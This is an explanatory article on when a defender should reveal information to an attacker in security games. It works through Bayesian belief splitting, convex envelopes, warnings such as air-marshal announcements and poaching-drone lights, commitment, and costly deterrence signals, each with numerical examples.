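# When a defender should signal to a belief-updating attacker in zero-sum security games

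## What signaling to an attacker means

A guard protects a warehouse with two doors and knows which lock is broken. A burglar knows only that one of them is, and he watches where she goes. If she stays by the broken door, she protects it but also shows him where to break in. Game theorists treat her problem as a game of incomplete information, in which one side knows something that the other has to infer from what it sees. She has to decide how much her movements should reveal, and the answer may depend on what the burglar already believes. Network defenders face the same choice when they plant decoy machines or disguise real ones. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) reviews 24 articles on this kind of deception.

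The guard (the defender) and the burglar (the attacker) play a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses. Each outcome can therefore be described by a single number, the defender's loss, which she wants low and the attacker wants high. The *state* is the fact that she knows and he doesn't, in this case which lock is broken. His *belief* is the probability he gives to each possible state. With two doors, it can be written as one number, the probability that the north lock is the broken one. His belief before he has seen anything is the *prior*, and his belief afterwards is the *posterior*. The *value* of the game is the expected loss that each side can guarantee against the other's best play.

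Anyone who knows a player's strategy can infer from her actions things he cannot see. Kartik, Nayyar and Mitra (2021), in *Common Information Belief based Dynamic Programs for Stochastic Zero-sum Games*, call this implicit communication *signaling*, and point out that it helps teammates coordinate but can do severe damage when an adversary is watching. The defender signals when she acts with different probabilities in different states, and she is *silent* when they are the same in every state. A guard who tosses a coin each evening to pick a door is silent, while one who stays at home only when the north lock is broken is signaling. Under *full disclosure* the attacker learns the state for certain, while *partial disclosure* changes his belief but leaves him uncertain. For silence, full disclosure and partial disclosure, Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, uses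 the terms nonrevealing, completely revealing and partially revealing strategies, and Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception*, use pooling, separating and partially pooling equilibria.

### How an action moves a belief

Suppose the burglar starts from a prior of 0.5. The guard walks to the north door on 80% of the evenings when the north lock is broken, and on 20% of the evenings when the south lock is. Tonight he sees her walk north. Bayes' rule gives his posterior:

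(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

In a hundred such evenings, she would walk north fifty times, and on forty of those the north lock would be the broken one. The burglar can calculate this only because he knows the 80% and the 20%. If she had been silent, the two percentages would have been equal and cancelled out, so his estimate would still be 0.5.

A walk south lowers his belief to 0.2 by the same reasoning. The two walks are equally likely, so his posteriors average 0.5, which is his prior. The average posterior equals the prior for any prior and any signaling rule the attacker knows. With a prior of 0.3 and the same guard, she walks north on 38 of 100 evenings. The north lock is broken on 24 of those, so his posterior is about 0.63. She walks south on the other 62, and the north lock is broken on 6 of those, so his posterior is about 0.10. Weighted by how often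 each walk occurs, the posteriors average (24 + 6)/100, or 0.3. So if one of the guard's actions raises his belief that the north lock is broken, another must lower it.

The average is also the only constraint. A *split* is a spread of the prior into several posteriors whose average is the prior, and a result known as the splitting lemma guarantees that a defender who can choose her probabilities freely can produce any split she likes. Tomala (2021), in *Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion*, gives the recipe. To bring about a given posterior with a given overall frequency, she sends the matching signal in each state with probability

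frequency × (posterior probability of the state) / (prior probability of the state).

To split the attacker's belief of 0.5 into 2/3 and 1/3, each half the time, the defender sends a given signal with probability 2/3 in one state and 1/3 in the other. The guard walks towards the broken door on two evenings out of three.

### Splits and the cost curve

Whether such a split is worth making depends on how the defender's expected loss varies with the attacker's belief. In the warehouse example, suppose a break-in at the door with the sound lock fails, so the defender loses nothing. At the door with the broken lock, the defender loses 12 if nobody is there and 6 if someone is. The guard takes her walk at dusk and goes home. A night guard, who saw the walk but learned nothing else from her, then picks a door to stand at, and the burglar simultaneously picks a door to try. Both know her rule for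 the walk, so they hold the same belief, p, that the north lock is the broken one.

At p = 0.5, the night guard's best strategy is to choose a door by tossing a coin. Whichever door the burglar tries, he finds the broken lock half the time, and the damage then averages 9, so the expected cost is 4.5. At p = 2/3, the guard stands at the north door. An attack there costs 2/3 × 6 = 4 on average, and an attack on the south door costs 1/3 × 12 = 4, so the burglar has no reason to prefer either door. At p = 1, both the guard and the burglar go to the north door, and the cost is 6. As p rises from 0 to 1, the cost falls in a straight line from 6 to 4 at p = 1/3, curves up to a peak of 4.5 at p = 0.5 and back down to 4 at p = 2/3, then rises in a straight line to 6.

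The straight line, or chord, from the point at 1/3 to the point at 2/3 is flat at a height of 4, below the hump. The guard moves the common belief to one end of the chord or the other by walking towards the broken door two evenings in three, which lowers the expected loss from 4.5 to 4. Full disclosure would raise it to 6. Wherever the loss curve lies above a chord between two beliefs, a defender whose prior falls between them lowers her expected loss by splitting the belief between the chord's ends. *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games* (2025) relies on the same step for two-player zero-sum games: if the loss from silence is not convex in the belief, the informed player can always do better by mixing.

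At each prior, the lowest expected cost that any split can reach is the height of the *convex envelope*, the shape a string would take if pulled tight against the curve from below. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a short argument, stated for payoffs, that no rule does better. The cost at each posterior is at least the envelope's height there. Because the envelope is convex, its average height over the posteriors is at least its height at their average, which is the prior.

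Where the curve bends the other way, signaling increases the guard's average loss. With a prior of 0.8, she loses 4.8 if she stays silent. If she split that belief evenly into 0.6 and 1, she would lose 4.32 or 6, which average 5.16. Beliefs between 1/3 and 2/3 form one *belief region*, a range in which the best rule has the same form throughout. Here, that rule is to split the belief to the two ends of the range. A prior of 0.6 leads to the same two posteriors as a prior of 0.5, but the higher one now comes up 80% of the time. Outside that region, she gains nothing by signaling.

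The shape of the curve depends on what the night guard can do with the information. The table keeps the prior at 0.5 and varies only the damage from an attack on a broken door where the night guard is standing.

| Damage at the broken door when guarded | Cost of silence | Cost of full disclosure | Lowest cost | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | full disclosure |
| 6 | 4.5 | 6 | 4 | partial disclosure |
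| 12 | 6 | 12 | 6 | silence |

When the night guard stops every attack, the cost curve is a single arch that touches zero at both ends, and the guard at dusk should point to the broken door. When the night guard is useless, the curve is a V with its lowest point at 0.5, and any hint makes things worse. The second case reflects a more general result. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (2020) proves that in a broad class of zero-sum games, additional information never hurts the player who receives it. If only the burglar learns from the walk, the guard at dusk therefore cannot gain from it. Any gain from disclosure has to come from her own side using the information better.

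A defender who already signals as well as she can has nothing more to gain from signaling, so her loss is convex in the attacker's belief. *Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2019) finds the same for games that unfold over time, with a fully informed defender and an attacker who may be only partly informed. The value of these games is piecewise linear and convex in the *common information belief*, the belief about the state held by anyone who sees only what all players see. Reaching the envelope, however, requires fine control over what the attacker sees. If fog sometimes makes the burglar mistake a walk north for a walk south, the guard can no longer place his belief exactly where she wants it, so *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games* treats the envelope in noisy games as a lower bound on the loss.

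For payoffs, which a player wants high, the construction is reversed. She looks for chords that pass above the curve, and the best she can reach is the *concavification*, the lowest concave curve that never falls below the original. The idea comes from work on repeated games in the 1960s, but many readers know it from the courtroom example that opens *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prior probability of guilt is 0.3. With no evidence the judge always acquits, and with a fully revealing investigation she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Incriminating evidence then raises the judge's belief in guilt to exactly 0.5 and any other result lowers it to 0, so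 she convicts 60% of the time, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. Her beliefs still average 0.3. The game is not zero-sum, because the judge wants the right verdict and does not aim to make the prosecutor lose.

### Messages, actions and commitment

The guard could also shout across the street that the north lock is fine. Economists call a message that doesn't by itself change anyone's payoff *cheap talk*. In the original model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a better-informed sender in effect reports only the range in which her information lies, and she can credibly convey more the closer her interests are to the listener's. The players in a two-player zero-sum game have no common interests. Wolitzky notes that every equilibrium of such a game gives them the same payoffs as babbling, in which the messages carry no information.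 The guard can always babble and the burglar can always ignore him, so neither can do better than in a game without messages. This result did not apply to the walk at dusk because a third person was watching.

Most of what a defender does is not cheap talk in this sense. Suppose the guard herself, rather than the night guard, stands at one of the doors until morning, and the burglar sees her before he chooses. Her position now both protects a door and informs him. Renault calls this the dilemma of the informed player, who cannot use the information without revealing it. If she always stands at the broken door, the burglar goes there too and she loses 6. If she tosses a coin to decide where to stand, he tries the unguarded door, which has the broken lock half the time, and she again loses 6 on average. Her best rule is to stand at the broken door on two nights out of three. The burglar then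 expects 2/3 × 6 from the guarded door and 1/3 × 12 from the unguarded one, so she loses 4 on average whichever he chooses.

Both of her rules, for the walk and for the night-long post, assume that the burglar knows the odds. A defender has *commitment* when she fixes her signaling rule first and the attacker knows the rule when he responds. Security models often build in commitment by making the defender a leader and the attacker a follower who observes and reacts, as Pawlick and colleagues describe. This assumption can be hard to meet. If the burglar went wherever the dusk walk pointed, and the night guard did too, the guard would want to walk to the sound door every time, and soon nobody would believe her walk. Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings where the assumption is reasonable, including legal duties to disclose, published grading policies and clinical trials that researchers must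 register in advance.

Commitment matters less than one might expect in a two-player zero-sum game that has a value. The guard who stands at a door all night loses nothing by publishing her odds, because the burglar can guarantee her an expected loss of 4 without knowing them. If he goes to the guarded door two times in three, her expected loss is 4 wherever she stands. This is no longer true when the night guard is included. If the two guards shared a secret code, the night guard would always stand at the right door, the burglar would learn nothing from the walk, and the expected loss would fall to 3.

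The benefit of commitment is easiest to see when interests are only partly opposed. *Games with incomplete information* (Forges, 2019) gives an example in which the sender's payoff is 0 with silence, 2 with cheap talk and 2.8 with commitment. The informative message is the same in the last two cases and leaves the listener indifferent between the sender's favorite action, worth 3 to the sender, and the sender's worst, worth 0. Under cheap talk, the listener must respond to this message with the worst action a third of the time, because otherwise the sender would send it whatever the truth. Commitment prevents the sender from doing that, so the listener can always respond with the favorite action.

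Commitment can change what a costly action signals. In *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026), a defender of high or low type faces a challenger and can burn money as a signal. Without commitment, a high type has to burn enough that a low type would not imitate it. With commitment, the action only has to differ from doing nothing, and the defender does even better if burning money signals a low type and doing nothing signals a high one.

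## Warnings that only the attacker can use

The walk at dusk helped because the night guard also saw it and could choose a better door. Most warnings don't give another defender useful information. When a captain announces that an air marshal is on board, a hijacker may hear it, but the announcement doesn't change where any marshal sits. Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues, in *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games* (2015), worked out when such a warning is worth giving.

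### A warning on arrival

In the first stage of the game, the defender assigns her guards to targets at random. The attacker has watched her long enough to know the probabilities, but he doesn't know where the guards are today when he picks a target. In the second stage, he arrives at the target and still can't tell whether it is covered. The defender knows, and she sends him a signal according to a rule that she has committed to and he knows. He then attacks or retreats.

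Suppose the attacker gains 1 by attacking an uncovered target, loses 1 by attacking a covered one, and gets 0 by retreating. The defender covers each target a third of the time. Without a signal he attacks, because he expects 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Now suppose she warns him every time the target is covered and half the time when it is not. In 300 approaches, the target is covered 100 times and uncovered 200 times. He hears 200 warnings, 100 true and 100 false, so attacking after a warning would gain him nothing on average, and he retreats. In the other 100 approaches he hears no warning, knows the target is uncovered, and attacks, gaining 1 each time. His average gain is 100/300 = 1/3 per approach, the same as without warnings.

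A zero-sum defender therefore gains nothing, because her false warnings prevented 100 successful attacks but her true ones prevented 100 arrests. A defender who loses 1 from a successful attack and gains nothing from an arrest would give up nothing when the attacker flees from a covered target, so her loss would fall from 2/3 to 1/3. In the table, the defender always warns at covered targets and gives false warnings at a varying share of uncovered ones.

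| False warnings at uncovered targets | Attacker's response to a warning | Loss, zero-sum defender | Loss, defender who gains nothing from arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (full disclosure) | retreats | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/4 | retreats | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | retreats | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3/4 | attacks | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| all (silence) | attacks | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Until the defender gives false warnings at half of the uncovered targets, each additional one scares the attacker away from an uncovered target. Above half, false warnings outnumber true ones and he ignores all warnings. At exactly half he is indifferent, and Xu and colleagues assume that he then does what the defender prefers. She could avoid relying on this assumption by giving false warnings at 49% of uncovered targets, which would reduce her payoff only slightly.

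The cost curves from the previous section show the same thing. Let u be the attacker's belief that the target is uncovered. The zero-sum defender's cost is 0 up to u = 1/2 and then rises in a straight line to 1, so the curve is convex and no chord passes below it. The other defender's cost is also 0 up to 1/2, but there it jumps to 1/2 before climbing to 1. A chord from the foot of the jump to the end of this curve passes below the curve, and its height at the prior of 2/3 is 1/3.

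### Why a zero-sum defender cannot gain

The even balance in the example doesn't depend on the numbers. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020) point out in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* that more information cannot hurt a lone decision maker, because he can always ignore it. An attacker who has arrived at his target is in that position, since the guards have taken their places and nobody moves after him. A warning therefore cannot lower his expected gain, and because the game is zero-sum, it cannot lower the defender's expected loss either.

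*Information Disclosure as a Means to Security* (Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) shows that the defender cannot do better even by redesigning the guards' assignments and the messages together. The attacker can ignore any messages and play the strategy that guarantees him the value of the game without them, which is also why cheap talk was useless to the guard.

The argument holds only if the attacker's gain is the defender's loss and he is the only one who acts on the signal. The walk at dusk did not meet the second condition. The signal must also do nothing except inform. A siren that wakes the neighbors changes the attacker's prospects even if he ignores it. Finally, he has to understand the signaling rule or be able to ignore the signal. If any warning frightens him off, however often the defender bluffs, she should bluff every time, though experiments would have to show whether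 people behave like that.

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel cite an exact version of the result, due to Pęski, for zero-sum games with finitely many signals and actions in which each side makes its own separate observation of the state. A new arrangement of observations is at least as good for the attacker in every such game if and only if it gives him at least as much information as before and gives the defender no more. This means that he could recreate his old observation by adding noise to his new one, and she could recreate her new observation by adding noise to her old one.

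When a game is not zero-sum, information can hurt everyone who receives it. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel give an example in which two people take turns guessing the color of a card, and the second hears the first's guess. If they name the same color, they get $2 each. Otherwise, whoever is right gets $6. When neither knows the color, the second names the opposite color from the first, and each expects $3. When both know it, both name the true color and get $2.

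### Attacks that neither side wants

A warning can help when some attacks are bad for the defender and worthless to the attacker. Suppose he gains g at an uncovered target and loses h at a covered one, while she loses L from a successful attack and gains A from an arrest. He is indifferent about attacking when he believes the target is covered with probability g/(g + h). At that belief, an attack brings the defender, on average,

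(gA − hL) / (g + h).

In a zero-sum game, L equals g and A equals h, so the result is zero, and an attack worth nothing to the attacker is also worth nothing to the defender. If the result is negative, the defender would rather prevent such an attack, and the attacker is indifferent. Xu and colleagues prove that if the attacker would otherwise attack, warnings help the defender exactly when the result is negative. They also prove that the best signaling rule leaves the attacker's expected gain the same as it would be without signals.

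Their own example has nine air marshals for 20 identical flights. The attacker gains or loses 1, as before. The defender loses 2 from a successful attack and gains 1 from foiling one. Each flight has a marshal 45% of the time, so the attacker expects to gain only 0.1. That is enough for him to attack, and the defender loses 0.65 on average. A tenth marshal would have deterred him. Without one, she can have the captain announce a marshal on every covered flight and on nine of the 11 uncovered ones. The attacker hears an announcement 90% of the time and gives up. He attacks the remaining 10% of the time, and her expected loss falls to 0.2. With 99 marshals for 200 flights, it falls from about 0.52 to 0.02. The paper gives a formula for any such fleet.

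If the expression above is positive, the defender wants an attack that the attacker is inclined to skip. Xu and colleagues give the example of decoys, whose loss does her little harm. Suppose she gains 2 from an arrest and loses 1 from a successful attack, with the attacker's payoffs as before. At 40% coverage he attacks, and each of them expects to gain 0.2. At 60% he stays away and both get 0, so better protection has made her worse off. She can lure him back by giving an all-clear signal at every uncovered target and at two-thirds of the covered ones. A target with an all-clear is then equally likely to be covered or uncovered, so he is just willing to attack, and her overall expected gain is 0.4. Xu and colleagues show that more coverage never hurts her if she uses the best signaling rule. In more than 20,000 randomly generated games, optimal signaling raised the defender's payoff, and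 it did so most in games where she would otherwise have expected a loss.

### Speaking before the attacker chooses

Rabinovich and colleagues let the defender signal earlier, before the attacker has picked a target, and give her private information about the world as well as about her guards. In their example, there are two lowland pastures and two mountain pastures. Two rhinos always graze on the same type of land, one on each pasture. Suppose they choose the lowlands on 55% of days and the mountains on the other 45%. A ranger learns their location from radio tags and guards one of the two occupied pastures at random. If a poacher finds an unguarded rhino, he gains 2 and she loses 10. He loses 1 if he runs into her and 0.5 if he goes to an empty pasture.

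If the ranger reveals nothing, the poacher goes to the lowlands. His expected gain is only 0.05, but her expected loss is 2.75. Suppose instead that she publicly announces that the rhinos are in the mountains on every day they are there, and also on nine out of 11 days when they are in the lowlands. After that message, the rhinos are equally likely to be in either place, so no trip is worth making and the poacher stays at home. On the remaining 10% of days, he learns that the rhinos are in the lowlands and goes there, and she loses 5 on average. Her expected loss drops to 0.5, while his expected gain stays at 0.05.

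The result is different if the ranger's only secret is where the guards are. Rabinovich and colleagues prove that she should then reveal nothing before the poacher chooses, even if their interests are not opposed. When her secret is where the rhinos graze, the prior limits what her messages can do, because she can't decide where they graze. But she does decide how often each pasture has a guard. If a message about the guards would give the poacher a belief that suits her, she can assign the guards so that he holds that belief every day without a message.

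The captain's announcement works because the hijacker hears only one captain. Nine marshals can cover only 45% of the 20 flights, but an announcement on any flight leads him to put its chance of being covered at 50%. On an average day, two captains make no announcement, and their flights have no marshal. If he could listen to all 20 captains before boarding, he would choose one of those two flights. Xu and colleagues leave open what the defender should do about an attacker who surveys several targets before choosing one.

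Rabinovich and colleagues also simulated about 2,475 random games with 15 targets, varying how closely the attacker's gains matched the defender's losses. Disclosure helped less as the games came closer to being constant-sum (where the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same amount), and more as the number of possible states grew. They estimate that disclosure raises the defender's payoff by over 40% in at least half of all security games, though that figure depends on how they generated the random payoffs.

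Other settings have the same structure. *How Bayesian Persuasion Can Help Reduce Illegal Parking* (Hernández and Neeman, 2022) studies how a city should divide its enforcement between locations and what to tell drivers about it. In *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019), an auditor receives alerts about suspicious activity one at a time and must decide immediately whether to warn the user and whether to audit the alert.

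In Feng, Zheng and colleagues' *A Signaling Game Model for Moving Target Defense*, the defender moves a critical resource around a network so that an attacker can't be sure where it is. In their small example, the resource starts on one of three computers. A successful attack costs the defender 1 and gains the attacker 1, but each attempt costs him 1/3. Moving the resource costs her 1.5 times the square of the probability that she moves it. Without signals, she does best to make all three locations equally likely. He then doesn't attack, and her only cost is 2/3 for moving. With signals, she can leave the resource in place half the time, which cuts the cost of moving to 3/8. Half of the times it stays, she tells him so, and he attacks. Her other messages leave all three computers equally likely, so he doesn't attack. He therefore attacks a quarter of the time, and her total cost is 1/4 +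 3/8 = 5/8. His expected gain also rises, from 0 to 1/6. Both can benefit because her cost of moving is not a gain for him. Feng and colleagues also prove that signals cannot help if the cost of moving is proportional to its probability.

### Missed poachers and unseen lights

So far the defender has known the state and the attacker has received every signal. Both assumptions can fail for the drones that search South African parks for poachers at night. A drone with a thermal camera can alert rangers and switch on its lights as a warning, but the camera may miss a poacher and trees may hide the lights from him. Bondi, Oh and colleagues included both problems in a security game in *To Signal or Not To Signal* (2020). Their payoffs are not zero-sum. The defender loses more from an undetected attack than she gains from an arrest, on the reasoning that animals are worth more to ecotourism than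 to the black market.

The defender assigns rangers and drones to sites on a map, and decides in advance which neighboring site each ranger will check if nobody detects a poacher. The poacher knows the probabilities and picks a site. A ranger at that site catches him. A drone there might detect him, and it can switch on its lights whether or not it does. If it detects him, any nearby ranger comes. Otherwise, the rangers move to their planned sites. The poacher, who may or may not have noticed the lights, then attacks or runs.

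Bondi and colleagues let drones sometimes switch on their lights when they have detected nobody. The poacher knows that cameras miss people, but he doesn't know whether this one has missed him, so the false warning can still drive him off. A defender who believes that her cameras never miss will switch on the lights only after a detection, and she sees no point in sending a ranger to check a site where a drone has found nothing. The poacher can exploit both habits.

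On random maps with ten sites, one ranger and three drones, raising the share of poachers that the cameras miss from 0 to 90% cut the defender's expected payoff by 12% if she planned for the misses and by 210% if she ignored them. For lights that the poacher fails to see, the drops were 1% and 18%. When the defender ignored the cameras' misses, the poacher's preferred target had a drone 68% of the time, compared with 19% when she planned for them. He sought out sites with drones because she wrongly believed those sites were protected.

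Better cameras never hurt a defender who plans correctly, because she, like the attacker, can ignore information. If a camera misses few poachers, she can imitate one that misses many by disregarding some of its detections. Poor cameras can still be a bad investment. On maps with 15 sites, two or three drones were worth more than a fourth ranger when the drones missed 30% of poachers, but less when they missed 80%. In a simulation based on poaching hotspots in a real park, where drones missed 30% of poachers, a defender who planned as if they missed none did worse than one without drones. Bondi and colleagues had deployed a drone in South Africa, but they tested this strategy only in simulation. They also left out false alarms, reasoning that people can check the video.

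### When each action can carry only one meaning

Lights and announcements cost almost nothing, so the defender can use a separate message for each belief she wants to create, but military exercises and troop deployments are expensive. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* models the defender as a state that can burn money and holds something a challenger wants. A resolved state (the high type) will fight if attacked, and an unresolved one (the low type) will give in. War is costly for both the state and the challenger, so both benefit if the challenger stays home when the state would fight. The state would like challengers to recognize its resolve at no expense. But each action can lead to only one posterior, and only doing nothing is free. If doing nothing identifies one type, the other type has to pay for a different action.

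In one of the paper's numerical examples, the prize is worth 3 to a resolved state and 0.8 to an unresolved one. The state wins a war 60% of the time, and fighting reduces its payoff by 1.5. The smallest sum it can burn as a signal is 0.1. A challenger who is certain the state will resist attacks only if the prize is worth more than 1 to him, so certain resistance deters 40% of challengers. An unresolved state would therefore gain 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 if it were mistaken for a resolved one. Without commitment, a resolved state must burn at least that much. With these numbers, the paper's payoff formula gives the following results for the state, where higher is better.

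| Signaling rule | Payoff if 20% of states are resolved | Payoff if 80% are resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| No commitment: resolved states burn 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Commitment: resolved states burn 0.1 | 0.26 | 1.02 |
| Commitment: unresolved states burn 0.1 | 0.20 | 1.08 |

Under commitment, the rarer type should be the one to burn payoff, so the best rule switches when resolved and unresolved states are equally likely. In the previous section's geometry, each action has its own payoff curve, lower than the free one by the amount burned, and a split can take at most one point from each curve. The highest payoff achievable under this limit, called the *join envelope*, replaces the concavification. In this example it consists of two rising straight lines that meet at a prior of 1/2, where the slope becomes steeper, which can never happen in a concavification.

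The rule in the last row requires strong commitment, because a government that has just learned it would back down must pay to let its rivals know. The paper suggests laws or automated systems that would fix the response in advance, and cites the American DEFCON alert levels as a partial precedent.

A state can also make a public threat, which damages its reputation only if it backs down. In the example, an unresolved state won't imitate the threat if backing down would lower its payoff by at least 0.53. Resolved states can then prove their resolve without any loss, and the payoff when 80% of states are resolved rises to 1.10. If the strongest available threat is too weak to stop unresolved states from bluffing, burning a small sum under commitment is better at any prior. It also leads to fewer wars, because when threats are weak, challengers who suspect a bluff sometimes attack a resolved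 state.

### Claims that invite an attack

*Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019) models cyber conflict in which the defender can't commit in advance to how she will signal, and signalling uses none of her resources. She has either strong or weak means of retaliation and can claim either, and her rival can't check. She can't be sure whether he has attacked her, and if she retaliates when he has not, both of them suffer, so the game is not zero-sum. The two types of defender never both tell the truth all the time in equilibrium, because one of them would gain by lying. In some cases, however, a strong defender always claims strength and a weak one does so only part of the time, so the claim still gives the rival some information.

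Partly truthful claims can deter attacks. With one set of numbers, they lower the probability of an attack from 77% to 72% and raise the defender's payoff from −0.36 to −0.30. With another set, they raise the probability of an attack from 26% to 73%, but her payoff still improves slightly, from −0.260 to −0.249. In the second case, a claim of strength provokes an attack 96% of the time. A defender who makes the claim goes on to retaliate whatever she observes, so her rival suffers even if he holds back. She benefits because fewer of her retaliations hit a rival who did nothing, and because more of the attacks come when she is strong and gains most from striking back. The improvement depends on the comparison, since the game can have several equilibria with uninformative claims. Welburn and colleagues compare against the one with the fewest attacks, and they do not explain how the two sides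 would come to play one equilibrium rather than another.

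## One signal heard by a teammate and an attacker

A warning that only the attacker can act on does not help a zero-sum defender. It can help if a guard also hears it and can still choose where to stand. Kartik and colleagues model this case as a game in which one of two sites, left or right, is vulnerable. A lookout knows which one and sends one of two signals. The guard and the attacker both see the signal and have no other clue. If the lookout points to the vulnerable site, she sends the guard to the right place but also shows the attacker where to strike.

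Their game runs for fifteen stages. At each stage everyone acts at once, so a signal can only influence later stages. The one-stage version below is a simplification, worked out here from their cost table, with the signal moved ahead of the attack so that it can matter. It also drops a rule that keeps an attacker out of action for a while after he targets the wrong site. The costs to the defenders are unchanged:

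| Attack | Guard at the vulnerable site | Guard at the other site |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted, on the vulnerable site | 15 | 15 |
| Targeted, on the other site | 0 | 0 |
| Blanket, on both sites | 10 | 20 |

A blanket attack always does some damage, which the guard can halve by standing in the right place. The guard's position doesn't affect a targeted attack, whose outcome is uncertain.

### From beliefs to costs

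The guard and the attacker both know the lookout's rule and have seen the same signal, so they hold the same belief. Let m be the probability that the likelier site is the vulnerable one, which lies between 0.5 and 1. The guard should stand at the likelier site, because this lowers the expected damage from a blanket attack and has no effect on a targeted one. A blanket attack then costs 10m + 20(1 − m), or 20 − 10m. A targeted attack on the likelier site costs 15m. A targeted attack on the other site never costs more than 7.5 on average, so the attacker can rule it out. He picks the more damaging of the two that remain, and the cost is

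the larger of 20 − 10m and 15m.

As m rises, the guard is in the right place more often, so a blanket attack does less damage, while a targeted attack is more likely to hit. The two attacks do equal damage when 20 − 10m = 15m, which gives m = 0.8 and damage of 12. The attacker makes a blanket attack when m is below 0.8 and targets the more likely site when m is above it.

The defenders' loss forms a W when plotted against the probability that the left site is vulnerable. It is 15 at 0, 12 at 0.2, 15 at 0.5, 12 at 0.8 and 15 at 1. With a prior of 0.5, the loss is 15 if the lookout stays silent. It is also 15 if she discloses everything, because the guard is always in the right place but the attacker no longer needs a blanket attack. If she points to the vulnerable site four times out of five, the belief moves to either 0.2 or 0.8, and the loss is 12. No signaling rule can do better, since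 the curve never goes below 12.

At a belief of 0.8 the attacker is indifferent between his two attacks, and the defenders lose 12 whichever he chooses, so the result doesn't depend on how he breaks ties, unlike with some of the warnings. Small errors in the lookout's accuracy also add little to the loss. The defenders lose 12.5 if she points correctly 75% of the time and 12.75 if she does so 85% of the time, so a lookout who can't control her accuracy exactly should aim slightly low.

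### How much to signal at each prior

As in the warehouse, the best signal splits every prior between the two low points, here 0.2 and 0.8, into those two beliefs. Suppose the prior that the left site is vulnerable is 0.7. Over 600 nights, the left site would then be vulnerable on 420 and the right site on 180. To produce posteriors of 0.8 and 0.2 that average 0.7, the lookout has to point left on 500 nights and right on 100. The left site must be vulnerable on 400 of the nights she points left and on 20 of the nights she points right. She therefore points left on 400 of the 420 nights when the left site is vulnerable, and on 100 of the 180 when the right site is.

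The same calculation gives the other rows of this table. The gap is the difference between the two signaling probabilities, taken before rounding.

| Prior that left is vulnerable | Points left when left is vulnerable | Points left when right is vulnerable | Gap | Cost of silence | Cost of best rule | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 14 | 12 | 2 |
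| 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 12.5 | 12 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0 as the prior rises. At a prior of 0.8, the lookout points left every night, which is equivalent to sending no signal. Priors below 0.5 give the same results with left and right swapped.

The saving is (20 − 10m) − 12, or 8 − 10m, where m is now the prior probability of the likelier site. It comes entirely from the guard making fewer mistakes. If the lookout stays silent and the prior is 0.7, the guard stands on the left every night and is in the wrong place 30% of the time. The best signals reduce this to 20%. Each mistake adds 10 to the loss from a blanket attack, so reducing mistakes by ten percentage points saves 1. The lookout could reduce mistakes further by pointing more accurately, but the attacker would then switch to targeted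 attacks.

The two signals have very different effects when the prior is lopsided. At 0.7, the lookout points left on five nights out of six, which raises the belief only from 0.7 to 0.8. When she points right, the belief drops to 0.2 and the guard changes sites. She shouldn't point right every time the right site is vulnerable, because the attacker would then know from a left signal that the left site was vulnerable and would target it. So on more than half of the nights when the right site is vulnerable, she points left and the guard stays at the wrong site.

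### When the attacker is already fairly sure

At a prior of 0.9, silence gives a loss of 15 × 0.9 = 13.5. The lookout wants to lower the belief to 0.8, where the loss is 12, but the posteriors must average 0.9. If she splits the belief evenly between 0.8 and 1, the loss is 12 or 15 with equal probability, again averaging 13.5. If she splits it between 0.7 and 1, the lower belief occurs a third of the time and gives a loss of 13, so the average rises to 14.3. Full disclosure gives a loss of 15.

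Signals are harmless here only while every posterior stays at 0.8 or above. In that case, the attacker targets the left site whatever signal he sees and the guard stays there, so the signal changes nobody's action. Once a posterior falls below 0.8, the attacker changes his plan because another attack does more damage. The guard may also move to a better place, but the move only protects against a blanket attack, which the attacker was not planning before the signal.

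The threshold of 0.8 depends on how much damage a well-informed attacker can do. If a successful targeted attack does damage T and the other losses stay the same, the two attacks do equal damage at m = 20/(10 + T), for T between 10 and 30. From a prior of 0.5, the lookout should disclose everything at T = 10, for a loss of 10. At T = 20 she should point to the vulnerable site two times out of three, for a loss of 13.3. At T = 30 she should stay silent, for a loss of 15.

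### Why the no-gain argument fails

If only the attacker hears a warning, he can ignore it and do as well as before. In the lookout's game, the guard also hears the signal and acts on it, so the attacker can do worse even if he ignores it. If he always makes a blanket attack, as he would have done without signals, the guard now stands at the vulnerable site 80% of the time, up from 50%, and the expected damage falls from 15 to 12.

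The next table separates the two listeners. The prior is 0.5, and everyone knows who can hear the signal and how accurate it is.

| Who hears the signal | Silence | Correct 80% of the time | Always correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker only | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Guard only | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| Both | 15 | 12 | 15 |

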